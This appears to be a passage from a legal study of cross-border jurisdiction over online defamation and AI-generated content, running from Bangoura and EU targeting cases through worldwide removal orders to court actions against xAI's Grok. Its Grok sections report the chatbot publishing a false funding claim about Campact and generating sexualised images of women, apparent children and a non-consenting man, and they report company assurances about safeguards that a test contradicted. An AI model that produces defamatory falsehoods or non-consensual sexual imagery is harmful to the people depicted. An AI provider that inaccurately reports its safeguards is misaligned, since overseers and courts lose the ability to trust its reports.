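Cheickh Bangoura was working for the United Nations in Kenya when the *Washington Post* published two articles about him in January 1997. They reported that colleagues at his previous job in Ivory Coast had accused him of sexual harassment, financial improprieties and nepotism. He joined his family in Montreal the next month, moved to Ontario in June 2000 and sued there in April 2003.

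The first article appeared in a Sunday edition of about 1.1 million copies, of which seven went to subscribers in Ontario. The *Post* also put both articles on its website, free for 14 days and then in a paid archive. Only Bangoura's lawyer opened them in the archive, according to the Court of Appeal for Ontario's *Bangoura v Washington Post* (2005).

The first judge let the case proceed, reasoning that such a well-known newspaper should have foreseen that the story would follow Bangoura wherever he lived. Three appeal judges reversed that decision. Justice Armstrong wrote that nobody at the *Post* could reasonably have foreseen in January 1997 that Bangoura would be living in Ontario three years later. If the case could proceed, a person could sue a publisher almost anywhere in the world by moving there long after publication.

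Armstrong's second reason concerned Ontario's own publishers. Canadian courts generally enforce a foreign judgment if the foreign court had the kind of connection to the case that a Canadian court would require to hear it. By taking Bangoura's case, Ontario would have committed itself to enforcing judgments against its own newspapers from any country to which an aggrieved person later moved. An earlier Ontario case had illustrated this problem with the example of a man who rents out canoes in Algonquin Park and has to defend himself in Tokyo against an injured Japanese tourist.

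The judges didn't find *Gutnick* helpful. Gutnick had lived in Victoria at the time of publication, the website had some 1,700 Australian subscribers, and he had promised to sue only in Victoria and only over his reputation there. A group of media companies had asked the judges to adopt a targeting test, among other possibilities. Armstrong found these suggestions interesting but left them for a later case. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal in February 2006, according to *Cyber Libel Updates*, a list of Canadian internet defamation rulings.

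Canadian law has since moved closer to Australia's on whether a court can hear a case at all. In 2012 the Supreme Court of Canada replaced the eight-factor test that Armstrong had used with a list of connections presumed to be enough, including a wrong committed in the province. Online defamation happens where someone reads it, so a few readers there may be enough. A defendant can still argue that another country's courts are clearly more suitable. That argument succeeded in *Haaretz.com v. Goldhar* (2018), in which a Canadian businessman who owned a football club in Tel Aviv sued an Israeli newspaper in Ontario. Perhaps 200 to 300 people in Canada had read the article, compared with about 70,000 in Israel, and the Supreme Court stopped the Ontario case.

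Armstrong's point about foreseeability still makes common sense after that change, but it depends on a single date of publication. The *Post* published in January 1997 and Bangoura moved later. A clip that strangers keep reposting has many publication dates. If the doctor moves to Toronto next year, the user in Brazil can say that nobody could have predicted it, but someone who reposts the video after the move and names the doctor's new hospital in the caption can't.

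### Signs that a trader wants customers in a country

An EU regulation, usually called Brussels I, sets out which member state's courts may hear a civil case. People are normally sued where they live, but consumers can sue a trader in the consumer's own country if the trader "directs" its activities there, and victims of a wrong can sue at "the place where the harmful event occurred or may occur".

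The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, explained what "directs" means in 2010 in the joined cases *Pammer* and *Hotel Alpenhof*. Pammer, who lived in Austria, had found a freighter voyage on an agent's website and booked it with a German company. Heller, who lived in Germany, had found an Austrian hotel online and reserved rooms there. Austrian courts asked whether a trader directs its business to a customer's country just by having a website that can be opened there.

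The Court said no. The trader must have been minded, before it made the contract, to do business with consumers in the customer's country. Two kinds of evidence show this clearly: a statement that the trader serves that country by name, and payments to a search engine to bring in customers from there. Weaker signs can be enough, possibly in combination:

- a business that is international by nature, such as some kinds of tourism
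- a telephone number with an international code
- a web address ending in another country's code, or in something neutral such as ".com"
- directions for travelling from another member state
- mention of customers from several countries, for instance in their reviews
- a language or currency not generally used in the trader's own country, especially where customers can book in that language

An email or postal address doesn't count as evidence that a trader directs its activity to another country, since local customers need one too. Pammer also needed more evidence than the voyage's international route, from Europe to the Far East, because the Court pointed out that the company could have sold it only to Germans. He did not have to prove that the company did much business in Austria. The European Parliament had rejected a draft that would have required a trader to direct its activity "in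 a substantial way".

Language is a less reliable sign of whom a company is targeting when the content comes from generative AI. In 2010, a hotel with a page in Dutch had paid someone to translate it, presumably for Dutch guests. A chatbot may answer in Dutch because its training data contained Dutch, and the person asking may be in Canada. A literal reading of the Court's list would treat the languages of almost every multilingual chatbot as evidence that its company directs business at nearly the whole EU. A judge would probably learn more from prices in euros, a checkout page in Dutch or an advertisement in Utrecht, because a person at the company decided on those. A company that actually refuses Dutch customers has good evidence that it is not targeting the Netherlands.

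None of this helps the doctor directly, because the doctor never bought anything from the company. But the test matters to the doctor because judges have applied it in other fields.

### Brands, football scores and compact discs

In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the cosmetics company complained about sellers on eBay's British site. Some of the goods were outside Europe, and L'Oréal had never agreed to their sale in Europe. The Court of Justice held that EU trademark law covers an offer of such goods if it targets consumers in the EU, wherever the goods are. Otherwise sellers could avoid the law by keeping their stock abroad. It was not enough that people in the EU could access the site, because EU law would then reach sites meant for people elsewhere. The places a seller was willing to deliver to were especially useful evidence of whom an offer targeted.

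*Football Dataco v. Sportradar* (2012) is closer to AI because one company supplied material that others showed to the public. Sportradar, based in Germany, collected live statistics on football matches and stored them on servers in Germany and Austria. British customers saw them on betting companies' websites. The organisers of English and Scottish league football said Sportradar had copied the data from their database, in which they held rights under EU law.

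Sportradar argued that any copying took place where its servers were, but the Court held that an act of this sort takes place at least in the country of the person who receives the data, if there is evidence that the sender meant to target people there. The evidence here was that the matches were English and Scottish, the data came in English, and Sportradar had contracts with betting companies that served the British public. Sportradar's fees also counted as evidence if they took account of how much business those companies did in Britain.

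The judges relied on what Sportradar knew, or must have known, about where its data were going. A provider that licenses its model to a Dutch company can therefore target the Netherlands even if it has no Dutch users of its own. The video company, by contrast, had no contract with the stranger and did not know the stranger existed, so the stranger's repost can't show that the company intended to target another country.

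However, a claimant does not always have to show targeting to bring a case in an EU court. Peter Pinckney, a songwriter living in Toulouse, discovered that an Austrian company, Mediatech, had pressed his songs onto CDs without permission. British companies then sold the CDs through websites accessible in France. In *Pinckney v. KDG Mediatech* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a French court could hear his claim against Mediatech, even though Mediatech had not sold the CDs itself and might never have thought about French buyers. The French court could award compensation only for the damage in France.

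An AI provider looks more like Mediatech than like the dealer who sold the Robinsons their Audi. Mediatech made the copy, someone else spread it, and the harm arose in a third country. *Pinckney* concerned copyright, which each member state protects on its own territory, and it is uncertain whether courts would go as far for a false video made at one user's request. But a provider arguing that someone else spread the content would have a weaker case in a Toulouse court than in an Oklahoma one.

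### Where the victim lives

The Court of Justice has its own rules on where people can sue for injuries to reputation, privacy and image, which European lawyers call personality rights. The rules began in 1995 with *Shevill*, a case about a French newspaper that sold some 230 copies in England and Wales. The victim could sue in the publisher's country for all the damage, or in any country where the paper circulated, but only for the damage done there.

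The internet made the second option hard to use, because nobody can reliably count how much of an online article's readership, or of the harm, belongs to one country. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this problem in *eDate Advertising and MGN* (2011), which joined two cases. In one, a man convicted of murdering a German actor wanted an Austrian news site to stop naming him. In the other, the French actor Olivier Martinez complained that the website of the *Sunday Mirror*, a British tabloid, had reported that Kylie Minogue was "back with" him.

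The German and French courts asked whether accessibility was enough, or whether they needed a stronger link such as the number of local visitors, the language or the publisher's intentions. The judges required no such link, and they added a new place to sue, the member state where the victim has their "centre of interests". This is generally where the victim habitually lives, though their work may create a closer tie with another country. The court there can rule on all the damage because it is best placed to assess the material's effect on the victim's life.

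The Court thought this was fair to publishers too. When a publisher puts something online, it can know where the people it writes about are based, and so can foresee where they might sue. The High Court of Australia had answered Dow Jones with much the same reasoning.

Later cases clarified what each court may order. Bolagsupplysningen, an Estonian company, did most of its business in Sweden. A Swedish trade association put it on an online blacklist for alleged fraud, and readers left more than a thousand comments, according to Agence Europe's *Judge indicates how to decide which court covers cases of corporate defamation*. The company asked an Estonian court to order the material removed and award €56,634.99 in damages. The Estonian courts at first declined to hear the case, partly because the text was in Swedish and the lost turnover was in Swedish kronor, according to IRIS Merlin, a European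 database of media law.

The Court of Justice decided in 2017 that a company, like a person, has a centre of interests. According to IPPT's *CJEU on jurisdiction regarding online publications*, this is where the company does the main part of its business, even if its registered office is elsewhere. The court also held that a claimant cannot seek removal or correction of a page in the courts of every country where it is accessible. A court can award part of the damages, but it cannot partly remove a page, so the claim is "single and indivisible" and belongs in a court with jurisdiction over the whole dispute.

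That left it unclear whether the smaller claims, for local damage only, still made sense. Gtflix, a Czech producer of adult films, sued a Hungarian competitor in France, seeking compensation and the removal of disparaging comments from several websites. The French courts had no power to order removal, since neither side was based in France, but the Court of Justice let the claim for damage in France go ahead. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dissemination of allegedly disparaging remarks on the internet* (2021), the only condition for such a claim is that the content is or was accessible in that country.

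| Court | Damages | Removal or correction |
|---|---|---|
| Where the publisher is established | All | Yes |
| Where the victim has the centre of interests | All | Yes |
| Any other member state where the content opens | Only for damage in that state | No |

Lawyers call the last row the "mosaic" approach. It is the purest accessibility rule in this area of law, but it has little practical value because a claimant has to bring a separate case in each country, each for a fraction of the damages. Its main use may be to put pressure on a publisher that can't afford to defend itself in a dozen countries. It doesn't settle how far a removal order reaches beyond the EU.

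A court with jurisdiction may still be unable to apply its own law in full. In *eDate* the Court also held that an online service based in one member state generally must not face stricter requirements elsewhere in the EU than it does at home. Many American platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so a Dutch court hearing the doctor's claim against one of them may have to check what Irish law would require. A provider with no establishment in the EU can't invoke this protection.

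### A victim the article did not name

In April 2017 a regional newspaper in Regensburg, Germany, published an online article about a Holocaust survivor whose sister, it said, had been murdered in "the Polish extermination camp of Treblinka". Nazi Germany had built and run the camp in occupied Poland. The newspaper corrected the phrase within hours, after an email from the Polish consulate in Munich. A Polish survivor of Auschwitz, identified in court papers as SM, sued the publisher in Warsaw, arguing that the phrase had harmed his national identity and dignity.

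The article did not mention SM. In *Opinion on Case C-800/19* (2021), an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union before it decides, proposed a foreseeability test for such cases. The Court instead held in *Mittelbayerischer Verlag KG v SM* (2021) that victims can sue for the whole damage at their centre of interests only if the content contains "objective and verifiable elements" that identify them as individuals, directly or indirectly. Belonging to a large group such as the Polish nation is not enough, because its members live all over the EU and a local newspaper can't foresee a lawsuit in each of their countries.

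The doctor passes this test easily, because the video shows a real face and perhaps a name and a hospital. An invented video of "a Dutch doctor" taking bribes would fail it, however much it harmed the profession. In an intermediate case, which newspapers rarely produce, an image generator may invent a face for an imaginary criminal that happens to look like a real person. Friends would recognise that person, so the picture contains objective elements, yet neither the provider nor the user could have known whose centre of interests to look for. The victim would therefore meet the test as the judges worded it, even though their reason for the test would exclude the victim.

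### Products that travel further than expected

All the European judgments so far concern which court may hear a case, except for *L'Oréal* and *Football Dataco*, which concern the territory that a right covers. The EU's general rules on which law applies to wrongs are in a 2007 regulation called Rome II. It leaves out defamation and violations of privacy, so the doctor can't rely on it directly. The Dutch civil code applies the same rules to these wrongs by analogy, and a Dutch judge would normally start with the law of the country where the damage occurred.

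Article 5(1) of Rome II deals with damage caused by a product, and it is the clearest foreseeability rule in EU law. A court goes through three possibilities in order and stops at the first that fits:

1. the law of the country where the injured person habitually lived when the damage occurred, if the product was on the market there
2. the law of the country where the person acquired the product, if it was on the market there
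3. the law of the country where the damage occurred, if the product was on the market there

If the producer could not reasonably have foreseen the marketing of the product, "or a product of the same type", in the country whose law the list selects, the court applies the law of the producer's own country. The court can also apply the law of another country if the case is manifestly more closely connected with it.

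Suppose the American company also makes an app that suggests doses of medicine, and sells it only in Brazil. A trader unknown to the company resells it in the Netherlands, and a Dutch buyer follows its advice and falls seriously ill. The first possibility points to Dutch law, because the buyer lives in the Netherlands and somebody has marketed the app there. The company can argue that it did not foresee the app being marketed there, and its refusal to serve Dutch customers is good evidence. If the court accepts this, it applies the law of the American state where the company has its central administration. The argument fails if the company already sells a similar health app in the Netherlands. Ford lost in Montana for a similar reason, because it sold the same model of car there.

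The rule depends on where someone marketed the product, and reposting an output is hardly marketing the tool that made it. If a Dutch patient had merely read the dose in a screenshot on social media, it would be hard to say that anyone had marketed the app in the Netherlands. Lawyers disagree about what a court should do when none of the three possibilities fits. Many would apply the general rule, the law of the place of damage, which would protect the company less than if it had accidentally sold the app in the Netherlands.

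Article 5 will probably matter more for AI because a revised EU directive on product liability counts software, including AI systems, as a product. People had long disputed whether it was one. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury to body or mind, damage to property and loss of data, but not damage to reputation.

### The doctor's video under three rules

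The Brussels I rules on wrongs apply only when the defendant lives or has its seat in the EU. That excludes the American company and the Brazilian user, and perhaps the stranger. Against them a Dutch court would use the Dutch code of civil procedure, whose rule on wrongs closely follows the European one and which Dutch judges normally interpret the same way. The doctor's prospects of getting a Dutch court to hear the case look roughly like this:

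| Rule | Provider that blocked the Netherlands | User in Brazil | Stranger who reposted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Uncertain | Likely if the user posted the clip publicly | Yes |
| Targeting | No | Only with evidence of a Dutch audience | Only with evidence of a Dutch audience |
| Centre of interests | Uncertain | Likely if the user posted the clip publicly | Yes |

The stranger put the video where Dutch people could watch it, which is enough to meet the accessibility rule. The video also meets the centre-of-interests rule because it identifies the doctor, who lives and works in the Netherlands, so the Dutch court can consider all the damage and order removal. The stranger's motives don't matter under either rule. But under a targeting rule, the result would depend largely on the caption, as it does under the American requirement of express aiming.

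Suing at home helps the doctor if the stranger lives in Belgium, because a Dutch judgment is enforceable there without a separate approval procedure. But the American objections to foreign defamation judgments apply again if the stranger lives in Texas.

For the Brazilian user, the difficulty is whether the repost counts as the user's own act. If the user posted the clip on an open account, it was already accessible in the Netherlands before a stranger reposted it. If the user sent it privately, the doctor would have to persuade the court that the private message caused the damage in the Netherlands. In either case, the user would not be surprised by the location of the doctor's centre of interests, having chosen the doctor as the subject.

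The three rules differ most in their results for the provider. Under a targeting rule, the geo-block is almost enough for the provider to win. Under the other two rules the block doesn't help, because the doctor lives in the Netherlands and the video opens there either way. The provider would then have to argue that it isn't a publisher. The Court justified the centre-of-interests rule on the ground that a publisher is able to know whom its content is about, and the provider could say that this was true of the user but not of the company. The doctor would reply with *Pinckney*, where a company that had only made the copies had to answer for damage that others spread, and would add that the user had told the company's system exactly whose face to use.

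## From Yahoo to X: how far an order can reach

A court with power over a defendant still has to decide what to order and where in the world the order should apply. The Dutch doctor wants the false video removed everywhere, but a Dutch judge may hesitate to decide what people in Brazil can watch, and an American judge may refuse to help enforce the ruling. Both problems arose in a 2000 French case against Yahoo, an American internet company.

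### Nazi memorabilia at auction

Yahoo's American auction site listed nearly 2,000 Nazi-related objects, such as flags and daggers, according to the Associated Press' *Yahoo! Ordered To Block French Users* (2000). Displaying them in France was an offence. Two French organisations, the League against Racism and Antisemitism (LICRA) and a union of Jewish students, sued in Paris. In May 2000 Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to make it impossible for people in France to open the auctions. Yahoo replied that he had no jurisdiction and that no technology could do what he asked.

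Gomez rejected both arguments that November, in the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000). He accepted that Yahoo ran the auction site mainly for Americans, given its language, currency and delivery terms. But when someone connected from France, Yahoo showed them advertisements in French, so it knew it was addressing people there. Gomez reasoned that the advertisements also suggested Yahoo could tell where visitors were, since otherwise it was either wasting its money or misleading its advertisers.

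Three experts had estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of its French visitors. A French association of internet access providers, whose members served 87% of home users, told them that about a fifth of its members' connections used IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices online) that did not look French. Four-fifths of 87% is roughly 70%. Most of the remaining visitors used international providers or private company networks. French subscribers to AOL, for example, appeared to be in Virginia.

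Two of the experts, Ben Laurie and François Wallon, suggested asking visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality, which they thought would raise the figure to almost 90%. The third, Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, objected that people can lie and that some would find the question intrusive. Gomez adopted the declaration anyway and added that Yahoo could also stop deliveries to French addresses. He gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about $13,000) for each day of delay.

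In January 2001 Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions for everyone, including Americans, although Judge Gomez had ordered it to block access only for people in France. Yahoo said the French orders were not the reason for the ban. Gomez had pointed out that the company already refused to list human organs, drugs and live animals, so banning one more category would cost it little.

Yahoo had already sued the two French groups in California, asking the court to declare that Americans need not obey the order. According to a list of filings kept by EFF, an American digital rights group, a federal judge sided with Yahoo in November 2001, and the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in August 2004 because it found no jurisdiction over the French groups. Eleven judges of the same court reheard the case and dismissed it in January 2006.

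Eight of the eleven judges thought a court in California could hear the case, because the groups had sent Yahoo a demand letter, had American marshals deliver their court papers, and had obtained orders that required it to act in California. But three of those eight found the dispute premature, since Yahoo had changed its policy and the groups had not tried to collect any money. With the three judges who found no jurisdiction, they formed a majority to dismiss the case. The court never decided whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech blocked the French order. The three who thought the case premature doubted that the Constitution gives an American company a right to help people in France break French law.

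### Worldwide orders against Google and Facebook

Gomez had limited his order to people in France. The Supreme Court of Canada approved a broader order in *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* (2017). Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused its distributor Datalink of relabelling its devices and using its trade secrets to build a competing product. Datalink left the province, ignored court orders and kept selling online from an unknown location.

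Google had done nothing wrong, but buyers found Datalink through its search engine. Google removed 345 pages from the results on google.ca, and Datalink moved its goods to new pages. A judge in British Columbia, where Google did business, then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide.

Seven of nine justices upheld the order. Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so removing the sites only from google.ca would not have stopped the harm, and Canadians could have switched to another version of Google. Justice Abella thought most countries would regard selling pirated products as wrong. If Google could show that complying would break another country's law, it could ask the court in British Columbia to change the order. The two dissenters doubted that the order would work, because people could still find Datalink through other search engines.

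Google went to a federal court in California, where Equustek did not appear. In November 2017 Judge Edward Davila blocked enforcement of the order in the United States under Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from liability for material that other people supply. Google took this ruling back to British Columbia in 2018 and lost again. The judge there reasoned that American law allowed Google to ignore the order but did not forbid it from complying. Both rulings can therefore stand, and Google's incentive to comply comes from its business in Canada.

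The doctor could rely on Abella's reasoning, since a fabricated confession to fraud is a wrong in most countries. A worldwide order would be much harder to justify against a satirical deepfake of a government minister, because some countries would treat it as protected political speech.

The Court of Justice of the European Union was more cautious in two cases in 2019. *Google v CNIL* concerned people's right to have a search engine drop certain links from the results for their name. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for not removing such links from all versions of its search engine. The Court held that EU law doesn't currently require worldwide removal. Google must remove the links from its versions for every EU country and, where necessary, prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from finding them through its other versions. National authorities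 may still order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*, an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove a post that called her a "corrupt oaf". The Court held that EU law on online services allows a national court to order removal worldwide, within the limits of international law. A court may also order the platform to remove identical posts, whoever uploaded them, and posts with essentially the same message if the platform can find them without making its own legal assessment.

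That ruling is especially useful against redistribution, because the doctor would not have to identify and sue each person who reposts the clip. It works best on exact copies, which software can match. A user of a video generator can generate the same confession with a different office in the background, and a person may have to decide whether the new clip carries the same message.

### The bishop's stabbing

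On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon in a Sydney church, and an 11-second video of the attack spread online. *Global content orders* (2024), a paper from Bond University, reports that Google, Microsoft, Snap and TikTok cooperated with Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, to remove the video, and that Meta removed it after receiving a formal notice. X agreed only to geo-block 65 posts in Australia.

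The Commissioner thought this inadequate because many Australians use a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user seem to be in another country. Judge Kennett first granted a temporary injunction requiring X to hide the posts from everyone. In May he declined to extend it, for reasons given in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024).

The statute required X to take "all reasonable steps" to keep the material from users in Australia. Kennett agreed with the Commissioner that "users in Australia" meant everyone physically in the country, including people using a VPN. He also accepted that only worldwide removal would keep the posts from all of them. But he did not think it reasonable to require this, because an Australian official would then be deciding what people with no connection to Australia could see. Courts presume that a legislature does not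 mean to interfere in other states' affairs, and he found no clear sign that the Australian parliament had meant to.

The judge also doubted that the injunction would achieve much. Experts on American law for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce it, and people could still find the video on other platforms. The ruling was preliminary, and the Commissioner dropped the case in June 2024.

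The doctor has a stronger claim than the Commissioner had. The video of the bishop showed a real event, which people abroad may have had good reasons to watch, whereas the doctor's video is false in every country. The doctor would also be asking a court to protect an individual's reputation, much of which may depend on colleagues in other countries. Kennett's objection about foreign viewers would still have some weight, but those viewers have little legitimate interest in watching a fabricated confession they believe is real.

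### Resistance in the United States

Congress passed the SPEECH Act in 2010 after a Saudi businessman, Khalid bin Mahfouz, won a libel case in London against the American writer Rachel Ehrenfeld over a book that had sold 23 copies in England. Under the Act, an American court can enforce a foreign libel judgment only if the foreign court had proper jurisdiction and either the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does or the claimant would have won under American law anyway. A judgment against an online service must also be consistent with Section 230. In 2013 a federal appeals court applied the Act and refused to enforce a Canadian judgment against a blogger in Mississippi.

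The doctor's claim against the user or the stranger might satisfy the free speech condition, because falsely attributing a crime to someone is also defamatory in the United States if the defendant was at fault. A judgment against the platform would probably fail because Section 230 protects the platform from liability for a stranger's post. Lawyers dispute whether Section 230 also covers a provider whose own system made the video.

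The SPEECH Act covers only defamation, so it does not cover regulators' fines. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has tried to apply the UK's Online Safety Act to 4chan, an American message board. According to Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), Ofcom based its authority on 4chan's own statement to advertisers that over 7% of its users were British, its second-largest national audience. Ofcom asked for the company's assessment of the risk from illegal content and proposed a £20,000 fine when 4chan did not comply. Curcio (2026) reports in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that by September 2026 Ofcom had imposed £520,000 in penalties that year over age checks, the risk assessment and the site's terms of service.

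4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. They argued that Ofcom had violated their constitutional rights and should have served its demands through a treaty procedure instead of by email, according to the law firm Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*. On 15 September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case because American law generally makes foreign governments and their agencies immune from lawsuits. He added that the companies were using the courts as a "sword" when they could wait and use them as a "shield".

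That shield could be strong. In remarks that were not part of the decision, Contreras said that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties even when they are compatible with it. A regulator's fine over a deepfake could therefore be uncollectable in the United States even if the First Amendment did not protect the video. A victim's claim for compensation is not a penalty, so the rule on penalties would not block it.

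A month later Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts obstructed Ofcom, there would come a point where "we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer, called this an admission of defeat in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, but Dawes's remark was conditional. Even so, website owners had paid only two of the eleven fines Ofcom had imposed since March 2025, according to Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, who quotes the political site Guido Fawkes. Four of the sites had blocked British users and three were carrying on as before.

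Ofcom has had more success with its demands than with its fines. By Byrne's own count, it sent orders to about 200 American platforms and only four refused, all of them his clients. Byrne accepts that Britain has the right to block 4chan within its own territory. Two bills before Congress in October 2026, the GRANITE and HOMEFRONT Acts, would remove foreign regulators' immunity and let Americans sue them over such orders.

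### Anne Frank's manuscripts

The sites that blocked British users chose the same solution as X in Australia. In *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* (July 2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided whether such a block is enough when people can get round it with a VPN. Copyright in some of Anne Frank's writings lasts until 2037 in the Netherlands but has expired in Belgium. A group of Dutch and Belgian scholarly organisations published her manuscripts free on a website, in Dutch, and blocked visitors from countries where copyright continued. Visitors from elsewhere had to click a box declaring where they were. The Anne Frank Fonds, the Swiss foundation that owns the copyright, argued that the site still published the manuscripts in the Netherlands.

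The Court disagreed, provided the block is "state of the art". Publishers who install an effective block show which public they mean to reach, and people who get around it are not part of that public. The block need not be perfect, because if the existence of VPNs made every block ineffective, Dutch copyright would in practice stop Belgians from reading a work that Belgian law lets them read free. The Court also declined to require passwords or subscriptions, which would burden readers in countries where the work is free. If a block is inadequate, the publisher is responsible, not the company that supplied the VPN.

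The judges gave the clickable declaration no weight because it depends entirely on the visitor's honesty. Cerf had raised that objection in 2000, when Gomez relied on such declarations to raise the filtering rate from 70% to nearly 90%. A provider that asks people to confirm they are outside the Netherlands, without checking their addresses, should therefore expect little benefit. The Dutch courts still have to check that the scholars' block is up to date.

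The ruling concerns copyright only, but the video company could cite it by analogy. If a Dutch user reached its tool through a VPN, the company could argue that it had done what the law can reasonably expect to keep the tool out of the Netherlands. The argument would be weaker if the company took payment from a Dutch bank card, because it would then have reason to think the user was in the Netherlands, much as Yahoo would have known that a parcel was going to Lyon.

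### Copies that have left the service

Geo-blocking controls who can open a service, but it doesn't affect files that people have already saved. A reader in Antwerp could download the manuscripts and put them on a website with no block. The scholars would still have complied with the ruling, but the reader would probably infringe Dutch copyright, because the Court placed the duty to block on anyone who publishes such a work online and knows, or should know, that it is still protected elsewhere.

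The same is true of the clip that the Brazilian user downloaded. Gomez could fall back on delivery addresses because a dagger has to be shipped to its buyer, but a copied video reaches its viewers without passing through the company that made it.

What a court can achieve therefore depends on whom it orders to act:

| Order against | What it can stop | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | New videos of the doctor made with its tool | Every copy already saved |
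| User in Brazil | The user's own posts and further requests | Other people's copies |
| Stranger | The stranger's repost | Copies that viewers made of it |
| Platform | The repost and identical copies on its service | Other platforms and private messages |

Blocking the repost in the Netherlands would hide it from most viewers there, but someone in Brazil could still save it and send it to one of the doctor's colleagues in Utrecht. Removing it from the platform worldwide would make that harder, though the sender might already have a copy. An order against the AI provider, such as the one an Amsterdam court made against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, can restrict the supply of new material. Such an order would matter most to the doctor if the user kept making new versions to get past the platform's filter for identical copies.

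## Grok in court in Hamburg, Amsterdam and London

xAI, an American company, builds the chatbot Grok. People can use Grok privately through an app or a website, but it also has a public account, @grok, on X, a social network in the same corporate group. When a user of X addresses that account, the answer appears where anyone can read it. xAI therefore often publishes an output as well as generating it, and it can't always say that a stranger carried the output into public view, as the company in the doctor's example can.

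Courts in Hamburg and Amsterdam have made orders against xAI, and a British member of parliament is suing it in London.

### One line about Campact

Campact is a German association that runs political campaigns. On 6 August 2025 Grok answered a German-speaking user of X with a list of German organisations that supposedly relied heavily on state funding. The post listed Campact with a high share of federal money and cited a national news programme and parliamentary reports as sources. Campact denies receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, it does not even have the tax privileges that German law gives to charitable bodies. Campact discovered the post because the exchange was public, according to *Campact v. XAI*, a note on the case by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

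Campact asked the Regional Court in Hamburg for a preliminary injunction, an urgent order made before any full trial. xAI had a chance to respond but offered nothing to show that the statement was true. On 23 September 2025, without a hearing, the court banned xAI from repeating the statement, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It valued the dispute at €10,000.

The Hamburg court dealt with jurisdiction in three sentences of its order (LG Hamburg, *Unterlassungsanspruch*, 2025). It concluded that Grok's post was meant for readers in Germany because the post appeared under a German user's post, was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* points out that the court did not rely on the fact that people in Germany can use X and Grok.

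Because xAI is based outside the EU, the judges applied German rules rather than the European centre-of-interests rule. The test came from a 2010 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, in a case where a businessman living in Germany had objected to an English-language article on the *New York Times* website. The federal judges held that the circumstances, above all the article's content, had to make people in Germany considerably more likely to read it than a page that was merely accessible there. They did not require proof that the publisher had aimed the article at Germany.

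The Hamburg order is weak support for a general rule because it is preliminary and xAI barely contested the case. It also contains no territorial limit. The judges prohibited xAI from making or spreading the statement as it had appeared on the account, but did not say whether blocking it for visitors in Germany would be enough.

### What a German answer proves

Grok answered in German because the user wrote in German, and it would have answered in Portuguese or Finnish if the user had written in those languages. Nobody at xAI decided to write to Germans about Campact. The answer is therefore weak evidence of what xAI intended, unlike a hotel's translated web page. At most, it shows that xAI built a system for many languages and let it reply to strangers in public.

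The Hamburg judges instead used the language to work out who would read the post, and for that it doesn't matter whether a person or a program chose the words. Most readers of a German answer under a German post about a German association will be in Germany, and they are the people whose opinion of Campact matters most.

Language alone would not have linked the post to Germany, because Austrians and many Swiss people read German too. If the post had been about a charity in Vienna, its subject would have pointed to Austria. The *New York Times* article was in English, which identifies almost no country, yet it had a sufficient link to Germany because of its subject. In both cases the subject seems to matter more than the language. Automatic translation should make language matter even less, since a reader in Munich may soon see most Portuguese posts in German without asking for it.

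A private chat is harder to tie to a country because only the user reads it. If someone in Toronto asks Grok about Campact in German, the language shows only the user's preference. If the user then pastes the answer under a German newspaper article, the comment is clearly aimed at German readers, but by the user rather than xAI. Under the Hamburg court's reasoning, xAI is tied to Germany because its own account showed the answer to Germans.

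Someone who wanted to sue in Hamburg could also set up a case by asking @grok about themselves in German and waiting for a mistake. Nothing suggests that Campact did this. A judge who suspected it could ask how many other people had read the answer, which would be a better guide than its language.

### Offlimits against three companies

In late December 2025 Elon Musk announced that X users could edit pictures on the network with Grok. People used the feature to make sexualised images of women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In January the companies limited the feature to paying users and added technical restrictions.

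Regulators in several countries opened investigations, but Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, thought the investigations were moving too slowly. Supported by Fonds Slachtofferhulp, a Dutch victim support fund, it brought summary proceedings in Amsterdam, in which a single judge can make urgent orders. It sued X.AI LLC, the Californian company that provides Grok; X Corp., the Texan company that runs X in most of the world; and X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that runs X in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. Judge Messer ruled on 26 March 2026.

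The companies agreed that nobody should be able to make such images and said that worldwide safeguards had been in place since 20 January. According to the English translation of the judgment by the Amsterdam District Court (2026), their lawyers repeated this in writing on 9 March. The same day, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a sexualised video, and Grok did not check whether he had consented. The lawyers had also argued that no one could technically guarantee full compliance, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that the images had become impossible to make. Messer found reasonable grounds to doubt the safeguards and granted the orders.

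#### Why a Dutch judge could hear the case

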